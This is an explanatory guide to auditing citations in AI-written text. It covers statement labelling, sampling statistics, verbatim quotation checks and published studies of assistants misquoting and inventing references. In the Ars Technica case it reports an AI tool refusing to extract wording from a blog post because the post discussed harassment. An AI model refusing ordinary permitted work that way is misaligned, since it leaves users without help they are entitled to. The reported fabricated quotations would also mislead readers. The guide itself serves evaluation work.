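If the developers told the model how to place citations, the auditor can judge it by those instructions. Zhang and colleagues told their models to attach a marker to each claim, so the narrow rule was fair. When the instructions are unknown, it's better to report the figures from both rules. The wide rule also needs a stopping point, and a paragraph break is a sensible one. Both rules match a marker to the text before it, so the auditor has to correct by hand any marker that comes before its claim ("According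 to [A], ...").

Some systems remove the need to guess which text a citation covers. The agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* puts tags around each cited passage, and anything outside the tags counts as uncited.

### Labelling each statement

The next step is to label each statement as a quotation, a sourced claim or a synthesis. *TROVE* gives an idea of the work involved. Its classes are quotation, compression, inference and other. For each sentence, Zhu and colleagues ran three search methods over the source documents and kept the source sentences that at least two of them found. GPT-4o then chose among these and labelled how each one related to the sentence. The eight graduate students corrected its choices and searched the documents for anything it had missed. Even with GPT-4o's draft to work from, they needed about 510 hours for 5,199 sentences, or about six minutes each. At that pace, 100 statements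 would take about ten hours.

For the drafts, GPT-4o used ten finer labels, which the researchers merged into the four classes. The right-hand column below maps these to the three kinds used here.

| *TROVE* class | Finer labels in it | Label in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Copy, paraphrase, reordering | Quotation if the words are in quotation marks, otherwise sourced claim |
| Compression | Fusion, summary, distillation | Sourced claim if one source contains all of it, synthesis if it takes several |
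| Inference | Inference, expansion, generalisation | Usually synthesis, but sourced claim if the step is trivial |
| Other | Negation | Whichever label fits the wording, plus a note that the source contradicts it |

The paper's definitions put paraphrase under compression, but its list of merged labels puts it under quotation. So a "quotation" in this dataset may not contain the source's exact words, and the unclear boundary may explain some of the disagreement over labels.

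Language models have trouble labelling inference. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on the finished dataset, with search results to help it, it recognised only 299 of the 672 links that people had labelled as inference, and called 311 of the others compression. It also applied the inference label too freely, giving it to 979 links, of which people had labelled only 299 as inference. These results probably overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, since the human labels began as corrections of its own drafts. GPT-4o is now an old model, but when Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5 and thirteen other models in 2026, inference was still much harder for them than quotation. If a program does the labelling, a person should at least review everything it labels as synthesis.

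Wei and colleagues dropped the "other" class from their dataset because it was rare and had no clear boundaries. An auditor should keep it, since finding contradictions is one purpose of an audit. Contradictions are rare in *TROVE* partly because its texts come from existing public datasets, without hallucinations from language models. AI text can contain hallucinations, so an audit of it also needs a "no source sentence found" label, which would be of little use in *TROVE*.

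Although no single source states a synthesis, a statement isn't necessarily a synthesis just because no single source supports it. Labelling statements that way would turn every failed sourced claim, such as an invented statistic with a link, into a synthesis, and every claim still labelled as sourced would pass the check.

The auditor should label each statement as a quotation, sourced claim or synthesis according to how it is presented. Recommendations, comparisons between sources, counts of sources ("two reports show") and words like "overall" usually signal a synthesis. If the wording doesn't settle it, the auditor can check whether the cited sources contain premises for the statement. If they do, the statement is a synthesis, even if the reasoning is poor. Otherwise, it is a sourced claim that failed the check.

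### Sentences that mix kinds

Mixed sentences are common. In one of *TROVE*'s examples, a sentence about womb transplants in Sweden draws on two news stories, compressing three of their sentences and quoting two others. In Wei and colleagues' dataset, the average sentence links to about two source sentences.

It is best to split a sentence that mixes types and label each part. The opening sentence of the sleep answer becomes a quotation and a sourced claim. "The gain had vanished by six months, so hospitals should not buy the app" becomes a sourced claim and a synthesis. If the parts can't be separated cleanly, it's safest to use the label that requires the most checking. Synthesis requires the most, followed by sourced claim and then quotation. Otherwise a conclusion can pass the audit unchecked because the quotation in the same sentence is accurate.

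Two people should label some of the statements independently. Some disagreement is normal, and the students in *TROVE* also disagreed. If two labellers often disagree about what counts as a synthesis, a separate pass rate for syntheses will not mean much.

### How many statements to check

Suppose an auditor picks 50 statements at random and finds support for 40. The estimate is 80%, but another random 50 would probably give a different figure. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small samples like this one:

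$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of statements checked, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Checking four times as many statements roughly halves its width, so 160 supported out of 200 gives 74% to 85%.

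The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 69% to 91% for the first case. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It also fails when every statement passes, because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

Sixty clean checks can't rule out a failure rate of about 5%. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent checks is $(1-p)^{60}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 4.9%. For $n$ clean checks, this limit is approximately $3/n$, so the auditor needs about 300 to bring it down to 1%. (With 60 clean checks, a two-sided 95% interval reaches 6%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.)

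These calculations assume that the auditor drew the statements at random, for example by numbering them and using a random number generator. They also leave out mistakes in judging whether a source supports a statement, which a larger sample doesn't reduce.

### Statements from the same report

Statements from one report tend to pass or fail together. The same model wrote them from the same search results, and one misread page can spoil several of them. Ten citations from one report therefore carry less information than ten from different reports. *GYROval* (2026) gives the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the loss, called the design effect:

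$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of citations taken from each report, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a report, which is 0 if the report makes no difference and 1 if all its citations pass or fail together. With 10 citations from each of 20 reports and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 0.2 \times 9 = 2.8$. The 200 citations therefore give as much information as $200/2.8 \approx 71$ independent ones. If 80% of them pass, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, rather than the 5.5 you would get by treating all 200 as independent.

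Each additional citation from the same 20 reports adds less information. At this correlation, citations from those reports can never be worth more than 100 independent citations, however many the auditor checks. Taking 2 citations from each of 100 reports also requires 200 checks, but they are worth about 167 independent citations.

Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, so the auditor has to estimate the effect from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error. For results that are either a pass or a fail, it comes to

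$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(k_c - m_c\,\hat p\right)^2}$$

Here $m_c$ is the number of statements checked in report $c$, $k_c$ is the number of those that passed, $\hat p$ is the overall pass rate and $n$ is the total number of checks. Each bracket is how far one report's passes are above or below the number expected at the overall rate. These gaps, and therefore the standard error, are larger when statements in the same report tend to pass or fail together. This standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Another way to estimate the error is to repeatedly draw whole reports from the sample and measure how much the pass rate varies. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this automatically.

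These corrections need a fair number of reports. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters; with fewer, the corrections tend to understate the error. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that the clustered interval was unreliable on small samples, for which they recommend Bayesian methods. For most audits, the simplest remedy is to take a few statements from each of many reports.

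Repeated runs add another level, because reports on the same question have to be grouped together. Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from random variation between answers to the same question. Asking each question again reduces only the second part. In Miller's example with yes-or-no scores, where the questions vary evenly in difficulty, answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third. Using twice as many questions would halve it for the same number of answers. So it is usually better to spend the budget on new questions, with a few repeats to show how much the runs differ. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because that changes the system under study.

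### A separate rate for each kind

A random sample reflects the mix of statements in the text, so it may contain very few syntheses. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing from each kind of statement separately. For example, if a text has 20 quotations, 60 sourced claims and 20 syntheses, the auditor could check 20 of each.

| Kind | In the text | Checked | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
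| Quotation | 20 | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Sourced claim | 60 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Synthesis | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The overall rate must weight each kind by its share of the text: $0.2 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 77\%$. Adding up the passes gives 45 out of 60, or 75%, which counts quotations and syntheses too heavily. Neither figure shows that half of the syntheses failed. A reader who takes away only the text's conclusions is relying on the syntheses, which had the lowest pass rate.

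The auditor checked every quotation and every synthesis, so the rates of 95% for quotations and 50% for syntheses are exact for this text. Sampling error comes only from the sourced claims and gives the overall 77% a margin of about 9 points. If the text is treated as a sample of a system's output in general, all three rates are estimates. Even ignoring the clustering, the result for syntheses, 10 out of 20, is then compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.

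Checking equal numbers of each kind is good for comparing them. To estimate the overall pass rate most precisely, the auditor should divide the checks in proportion to each kind's size times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is its pass rate. With these rates, this gives about 7 quotations, 37 sourced claims and 16 syntheses.

### Statements that a reader would act on

Some statements, such as a dose, a filing deadline or a recommendation to buy, matter far more than others. If there are only a few of these, a random sample can easily miss them. In a report of 100 statements with five recommendations, a random sample of 20 has a 32% chance of containing none of the five. It makes more sense to check all five and draw the other 15 from the remaining 95.

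The overall rate again needs weights. Suppose 3 of the 5 recommendations pass, and 12 of the 15 other statements sampled. Applying that 80% pass rate to all 95 other statements gives 76 passes, so the estimate for the whole report is $(3 + 76)/100 = 79\%$. The auditor should report the result for the recommendations, 3 out of 5, separately, because it is probably what a reader most needs to know.

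Oversampling is useful when the important group is small and an error in it would be serious. It helps little when the aim is to compare two systems' average citation quality, because every extra check on the important group leaves one fewer for the rest. The auditor should decide what counts as important before seeing any results.

### Citations that look wrong

Experienced auditors often go straight to the citations that look wrong, such as a suspiciously exact figure or a link to a home page. This is a good way to find errors, but it can't give an error rate for the whole set. Suppose an auditor picks 20 odd-looking citations out of 500 and 12 of them fail. The 60% failure rate applies only to those 20. Because the other 480 weren't checked, these results alone can't rule out any total from 12 failures (2.4%) to 492 (98.4%).

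The auditor can still use these checks by treating the suspicious citations as a separate group and sampling the rest at random. If 6 of 48 citations drawn at random from the other 480 fail, the failure rate is 12.5%, which suggests about 60 failures among the 480. Adding the 12 known failures gives about 72 out of 500, or 14.4%. For this estimate to hold, the auditor has to finish the list of suspicious citations before drawing the random sample, and can't move a citation onto the list after seeing it fail.

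## Checking quotations against the source

Quotations are the easiest of the three kinds of statement to check, because a program can search the source for the quoted words. This mechanical test, the verbatim check, shows whether the words are there. A person still has to find out who said them and whether the writer has used them fairly. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Get the text of the cited source and save a copy.
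2. Search it for the quoted string exactly as it stands (an exact match).
3. If that fails, remove differences in case, symbols and spacing from both texts and search again (a normalised match).
4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, search for the pieces on either side of it (an omission match).
5. Confirm that the speaker or author named in the answer produced those words.
6. Read the surrounding passage for anything that changes their meaning.

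If all three searches fail, a person should look at the source before marking the quotation as wrong, because file formats, translation and later edits cause false alarms.

### What the searches pass and catch

In their study of clinical answers, Zhang and colleagues give rules for all three searches that an auditor can copy. Their normalised match ignores case and the differences between curly and straight quotation marks and between types of dash. It reduces any run of spaces or line breaks to one space and removes reference markers, bullets and table markup. Their omission match splits the quotation at each ellipsis and ignores pieces shorter than ten characters. At least two pieces must remain, and they must occur in the source in the same order.

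The following extract, invented like the rest of the sleep example, comes from source A:

> After eight weeks, nurses who used the app slept 22 minutes longer per night. The app did not reduce sick leave. Some hospital managers believe that every night-shift worker should use it. Our six-month results do not support that belief.

| Quotation in an answer | Search result | What a reader of the extract finds |
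|---|---|---|
| "slept 22 minutes longer per night" | Exact match | Accurate |
| "our six–month results" | Normalised match | Accurate apart from a small "o" and a longer dash |
| "nurses who used the app slept ... longer per night" | Omission match | Accurate, with a harmless cut |
| "The app did reduce sick leave" | No match | The writer dropped "not" |
| "The app did ... reduce sick leave" | Omission match | The ellipsis hides "not" |
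| The app helped "reduce sick leave" | Exact match | The quotation starts just after "not" |
| "slept 22 minutes longer per night, so every night-shift worker should use it" | No match | The writer joined two sentences with an invented "so" |
| "slept 22 minutes longer per night ... every night-shift worker should use it" | Omission match | The splice joins a finding to somebody else's opinion |
| The trial concluded that "every night-shift worker should use it" | Exact match | The authors report this view and then reject it |
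| "2 minutes longer per night" | Exact match | The quotation cuts the number 22 in half |

A few changes to the program would remove some of these false passes. If a match has to begin and end at a word boundary, "2 minutes" fails. For an omission match, the program can print the words that the ellipsis replaces, so that a missing "not" is easy to see. It should also limit how much text an ellipsis can replace, perhaps to one paragraph, because a writer can find many phrases to splice together in a long document.

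The ten-character rule can pass inaccurate quotations and reject accurate ones. "Nurses who used the app ... never ... reduce sick leave" passes even though "never" isn't in the extract, because the program ignores pieces that short. "Slept ... longer per night" is accurate but fails because only one piece is long enough to count. It is safest to have a person read every quotation that passes only as an omission match.

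Too much normalising can also change the meaning of a quotation. Removing all punctuation turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg", and removing all spaces turns "not able" into "notable". NFKC, a common way of standardising characters, turns "10²" into "102".

Some programs accept a quotation if it is similar enough to a passage in the source. Similarity can help find the passage the writer probably had in mind, but a quotation can be very similar to its source and still be wrong. For example, dropping "not" from "The app did not reduce sick leave" keeps 29 of the 33 characters but reverses the meaning.

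### The speaker and the surrounding passage

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, lists four ways AI assistants get quotations wrong. An assistant may invent the words, alter them, misidentify the speaker, or copy exact words without marking them as a quotation. A text search can detect invented or altered words but not the other two errors.

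In one of the toolkit's examples, ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited article contained those words but correctly attributed them to Yulia Svyrydenko, then a government minister. In another, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that the person was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance. To check the speaker, an auditor has to read back from the matching words to the nearest attribution and compare it with the answer's description.

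The verbatim check only looks for quoted text, so it misses words copied without quotation marks. An evaluator at the US broadcaster NPR considered such copying misleading and possibly plagiarism. To find it, an auditor can search for any run of ten or more words that the answer shares with its source.

Checking the speaker would catch an answer that presents the hospital managers' opinion in the invented extract as the trial's conclusion. It would miss an answer that correctly attributes the opinion to the managers but misleads by leaving out that the trial's results don't support it.

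Reading the sentences just before and after a quotation is usually enough to catch a missing negation or condition. For an opinion or a finding, the auditor should also read the source's conclusion, since an author may set out a view at length and reject it pages later. The auditor also needs to know what type of document the quotation comes from. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, describes an answer in which Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini also altered the wording, but an exact quotation would have been just as misleading.

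### False alarms

A check that accepts only exact matches can reject many accurate quotations. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched exactly, and another 23.9% matched after normalising. For Claude Opus 5, normalising added only 0.5%, so counting only exact matches would have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

PDF files cause many of the remaining false alarms. A PDF records where to draw each character on the page, so a program that extracts the text often has to infer where words and columns begin and end. It may leave a hyphen where a line broke in the middle of a word, merge two columns, or drop a page header into the middle of a sentence. Normalising doesn't repair any of these errors. The program can try rejoining words at line-end hyphens, but it should keep the original version too, because rejoining turns "long-term" into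 "longterm" if the line broke at its hyphen. If the search still fails, the auditor should look at the PDF page.

Figures and tables may contain no extractable text. Zhang and colleagues replaced those in their guidelines with descriptions written by GPT-4o. If a quotation matches one of these descriptions, the answering model copied it accurately, but the description itself could be wrong.

If an answer quotes a source in translation, even a perfectly translated quotation won't match the source's wording. The auditor has to find the passage in the original language and judge the translation. Speech that has been translated twice is harder still to check. If a German newspaper translates an English speaker and a model translates the newspaper back into English, the result will probably differ from what the speaker said and should not be in quotation marks.

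Web pages can change after the system retrieves them, so the best evidence for checking a quotation is the copy the system saved when it ran. If there isn't one, the auditor can use an archived copy from about the same date. If no suitable copy exists, the auditor should record the quotation as unchecked and report the number of such cases. Counting them as failures would mix the model's errors with gaps in the archive.

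### How often assistants misquote

For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers to news questions that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini (290 answers) and 4% for Copilot (190), which leaves about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined.

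The BBC had published its own audit in February 2025. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. That is a percentage of quotations, while the EBU's figure is a percentage of answers and includes only problems that the journalists rated as significant. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show whether assistants had improved, and neither figure covers the models available at the end of 2026.

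Many altered quotations look like paraphrases with quotation marks around them. In an answer about a Birmingham refuse workers' strike, Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It had reworded "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" from the BBC article it cited.

A news story can be an unreliable record of what somebody said. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. If a speaker's exact words matter, the auditor needs a recording or transcript.

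Exact copying may also depend on how clearly the instructions ask for it. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) had models turn interviews with parents into special-education plans and attach the parent's own words to each concern. They tested the models on ten synthetic interviews and ignored spaces when comparing quotations with the source, which is reasonable for Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 38 of 40 quotations verbatim and Llama-4-Maverick 34 of 36, but GPT-5.4 copied only 15 of 32 and Gemini 3 Flash 13 of 32. When the researchers also ignored punctuation, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both rose to 19 of 32.

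Chen and Ou's instructions didn't require quotations to be exact copies. Zhang and colleagues' instructions did, and 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations passed their check. The two tests also differ in language and task, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. The interview test is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 32 is 31% to 64%, before allowing for the quotations coming from only ten interviews.

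### Two cases in print

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library. An apparent AI agent had published an attack on Shambaugh after he rejected its code, and he had described the episode on his blog. The article quoted him as warning there that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". The blog contained no such sentence, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

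TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) describes a statement in which Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took responsibility. Edwards, who was ill at the time, had tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact wording from the blog, but the tool refused because the post discussed harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words, and didn't check it against the blog.

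Ars Technica retracted the article on 15 February and later fired Edwards. The site called the quotations fabricated in its *Editor's Note* (2026), while Edwards called them a paraphrase. In either case, searching one public blog post for the exact words would have shown that they weren't there. The match has to be in the cited source, because a search of the whole web would now find the false sentence in 404 Media's report, which reprints it in full.

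Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* (2026), about the effect of AI on truth, contained a wider range of errors. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* identified more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations, including these:

- The journalist Kara Swisher never said the words that the book attributes to her.
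- Two quotations from a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett do not appear in it.
- A quotation from the academic Meredith Broussard is genuine, but it comes from a radio interview and not from the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- A sentence quotes the philosopher Lee McIntyre twice. The first quotation is accurate, but McIntyre did not recognise the wording of the second.

A search of the cited book would find no match for either the Broussard or the Barrett quotation. Broussard's quotation needs only a new citation, so after a failed search it is worth looking for the words elsewhere. The McIntyre sentence shows why each quoted string needs its own search.

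In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) gives a final count of 26 faulty quotations in the book. It had gone through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders had challenged citations and removed obvious errors, such as dead links, but errors that read well remained. Rosenbaum also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. That would explain altered wording better than it explains quotations with no apparent original, such as the ones attributed to Barrett. But if AI changed even one quotation during editing, a verbatim check at the research stage was not enough, and someone needed to repeat it on the final text.

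### Exact quotations that do not cover the claim

A quotation can pass every check described so far and still support only part of the sentence it accompanies. This happened often in Zhang and colleagues' test of fourteen models. GPT-4o mini wrote the test's 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, which covered high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. For each subsection, it wrote a factual question, a patient case and a question about how to discuss the subject with a patient.

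The instructions were to write two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim. The researchers then filtered the claims in stages, checking whether each claim had a citation, whether at least one of its quotations passed the verbatim check, whether the quotations that passed supported at least part of the claim, and whether they supported all of it.

The table shows results for seven of the models in the first of three runs. All percentages are shares of each model's claims. The last column adds claims for which a later search found better quotations.

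| Model | Claims | Cited | Verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
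| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 both attach a verbatim quotation to about 98% of their claims, but the quotations fully support 75.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's. Decoding methods that force a model to copy exactly would therefore hardly help Claude Opus 5. Many claims from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini fail before support is checked, because these models leave out citations or misquote.

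Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims with verbatim quotations that did not fully support them. In 347 of these, the claim added a detail that was missing from the quotation. For example, the model recommended 81 mg of aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quotation included the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quotation, for example by changing "may consider" to "should".

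The LLM judge that assessed support saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, so its verdict shows whether a reader could verify the claim from the quotations alone. That is useful to a busy clinician, but it is weak evidence of whether the claim is correct. The judge would reject the aspirin claim even if the next sentence of the guideline gave the starting date, so these failures don't show that the claims were false, or even that the guidelines failed to support them.

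Zhang and colleagues tested how much evidence the models had left out by taking partly supported claims that added a detail beyond the quoted evidence and having an LLM search everything the answering model had read. The search could return only passages that passed the verbatim check. It found the missing support for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 such claims, which raised the model's fully supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. The evidence for the 85.1% figure is weaker than for the 37.1%, because the same LLM found the passages and judged whether they were sufficient, and the researchers report no human check of its judgments. The result still suggests that Claude Opus 5 mostly had the evidence but quoted too little of it.

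The instructions were partly responsible, since they asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, Claude Opus 5's share rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%, which still left a large gap between them. The quotations became about 27% longer on average across all the models.

The judge may have been slightly too strict. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but one would have upgraded 4 of its 30 "partially supported" verdicts to full support, and the other would have upgraded 5. If the judge was equally strict throughout, the 37.1% for Claude Opus 5 is 8 to 10 points too low, and the 75.6% for GPT-5.4 is 3 to 4 points too low. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise correction. The ranking of the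 two models is more certain, because GPT-5.4 also did far better than Claude Opus 5 when GPT-5 mini or Grok 4.3 was the judge.

Because the judge saw only the quotation, it could also pass claims it should have failed. If a guideline recommends a drug in one sentence and rules it out for pregnant patients in the next, a model could quote the first sentence exactly and recommend the drug to everyone. The judge would count that claim as fully supported, and only someone who read further in the guideline would find the mistake.

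## Checking sourced claims against the cited page

A sourced claim gives a program no exact words to search for, so a person or a model has to read the cited page and judge it. The article *When fluency outpaces provenance* divides the job into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. In practice there are five checks, which get harder in this order:

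1. The source exists.
2. It opens.
3. It is on the topic of the statement.
4. It supports every part of the statement.
5. It suits the question that the user asked.

A program can do most of the first two checks. Many citations pass the early checks but fail the fourth, which tests whether the page supports the statement, so a high share of working links is weak evidence of support. The fifth check, on the quality of the source, is separate because a poor source can fully support a statement.

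### Does the source exist?

Models that can't look anything up often invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). They removed one reference from each of 69 published passages, asked the models to supply it without web search, and looked for each title in four bibliographic indexes. Overall, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026, and ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across all 26. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined 52.1% of the requests and invented 21.3% of the references it did give.

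The test may be harder than ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 removed references were fabrications that had been published, and there may be no real paper that fits those passages. But Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found a similar range, from 14% to 95%, when they asked 13 models for references on computer-science topics.

Search makes models much less likely to invent web addresses. Wu, Wu and colleagues found in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) that only 40% to 70% of the addresses from models without web access were valid, while GPT-4 with search did not have this problem. Later systems with search still invented some addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the links from ten systems of the 2024–25 generation. If a link failed, they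 looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed the address as stale if it had an archived copy and as invented if it did not.

By this test, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were invented, and 5.4% to 18.5% did not open. Google's deep research agent had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's agent had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% invented ones, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. The test counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, which raises the invented rates. These rates also aren't directly comparable with those for models without search, because Topaz and colleagues looked for titles, while Rao and colleagues looked for addresses.

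To check a reference to a paper, an auditor should search for the title in more than one index, then confirm that the identifier leads to the same paper and that the listed authors are correct. In one of Topaz and colleagues' cases, a model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time, but Opus listed the authors correctly for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for only 28.7%. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

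A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fake. Xu and colleagues ran an automated title search on the reference lists of 56,381 published papers on AI and computer security. The search flagged 2,530 references, but human reviewers found that only 739 were invalid. Those 739 appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers checked. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

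### Does it open, and is it on the topic?

Some real pages refuse automated requests. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download every page that ten AI search models had cited and succeeded for only 58.3% of the addresses. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block programs. Rao and colleagues left out pages that returned the "forbidden" code, because 99.7% of them were live in an audit with a real browser. Onweller and colleagues counted such pages as failed links. An auditor should try a normal browser, then an archive, and list any page that still won't open as unchecked, as with quotations.

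Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links. It also doesn't check the pages' content, so a model can replace a dead link with a live one that doesn't support the statement.

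Checking the topic takes only a glance at the title and first paragraphs. It catches gross errors, such as the orthodontics paper, but any page about the sleep app would pass this check as a source for any statement about the app.

### Does it support every part of the statement?

Once the statement can stand alone, the auditor lists its parts and looks for a passage that supports each one. Ideally, the auditor also reads on for anything that contradicts them. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, rate a source as giving full support if it supports everything in the statement, partial support if it supports some of it, and no support if it supports none.

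The sleep answer's claim that the nurses' extra sleep "had vanished by six months" has three parts: the nurses had gained some sleep, the researchers measured again at six months, and the gain was gone by then. Source A supports the first two. For the third, it reports only no significant difference between the groups.

A non-significant result is compatible with no difference but doesn't show that the difference is zero. Suppose the nurses with the app were still sleeping 9 minutes longer at six months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 minutes less to 22 minutes more. That difference isn't significant, but the best estimate is still about two-fifths of the original 22 minutes, so the right verdict is partial support. "The trial found no significant difference at six months" would get full support.

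A more lenient auditor might accept "vanished" as everyday shorthand. Either rule can work if the auditor writes it down and applies it to every statement. The claim would also pass the "according to" test if A itself stated that the effect disappeared, and the weak inference would then originate in A.

### Citation precision and recall

The two standard scores summarise these verdicts. Citation recall counts the statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision counts the citations that support at least part of their statement.

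The next example is an invented answer. It has six citations and five statements that need a citation. A and C are the two trials of the sleep app.

| Statement | What the cited sources contain | Full support? | Citations that support something |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app did not reduce sick leave [A]. | All of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| One trial enrolled 120 nurses and another 900 people [A][C]. | A has the first number and C the second | Yes | 2 of 2 |
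| After eight weeks, users slept 22 minutes longer per night [A]. | All of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The trial of 120 nurses cost $2 million [A]. | The number of nurses, but no cost | No | 1 of 1 |
| The app is free [C]. | Nothing about the price | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Five of the six citations support something, so precision is 83%. Either score can be high while the other is very low. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

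The citation for the $2 million claim counts towards precision here because A mentions the 120 nurses. Liu and colleagues are stricter, and count a partly supporting citation only if the sources cited for the statement fully support it together and none does so alone. By that rule, A and C still count in the second row, but the citation in the fourth row doesn't, and precision falls to four out of six, or 67%.

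Liu and colleagues introduced both scores in an early 2023 audit of four AI search engines. Human raters found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5%, but the products have changed too much since then for these figures to apply today. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) credits the versions that score individual claims to ALCE, a benchmark Gao and colleagues published in 2023.

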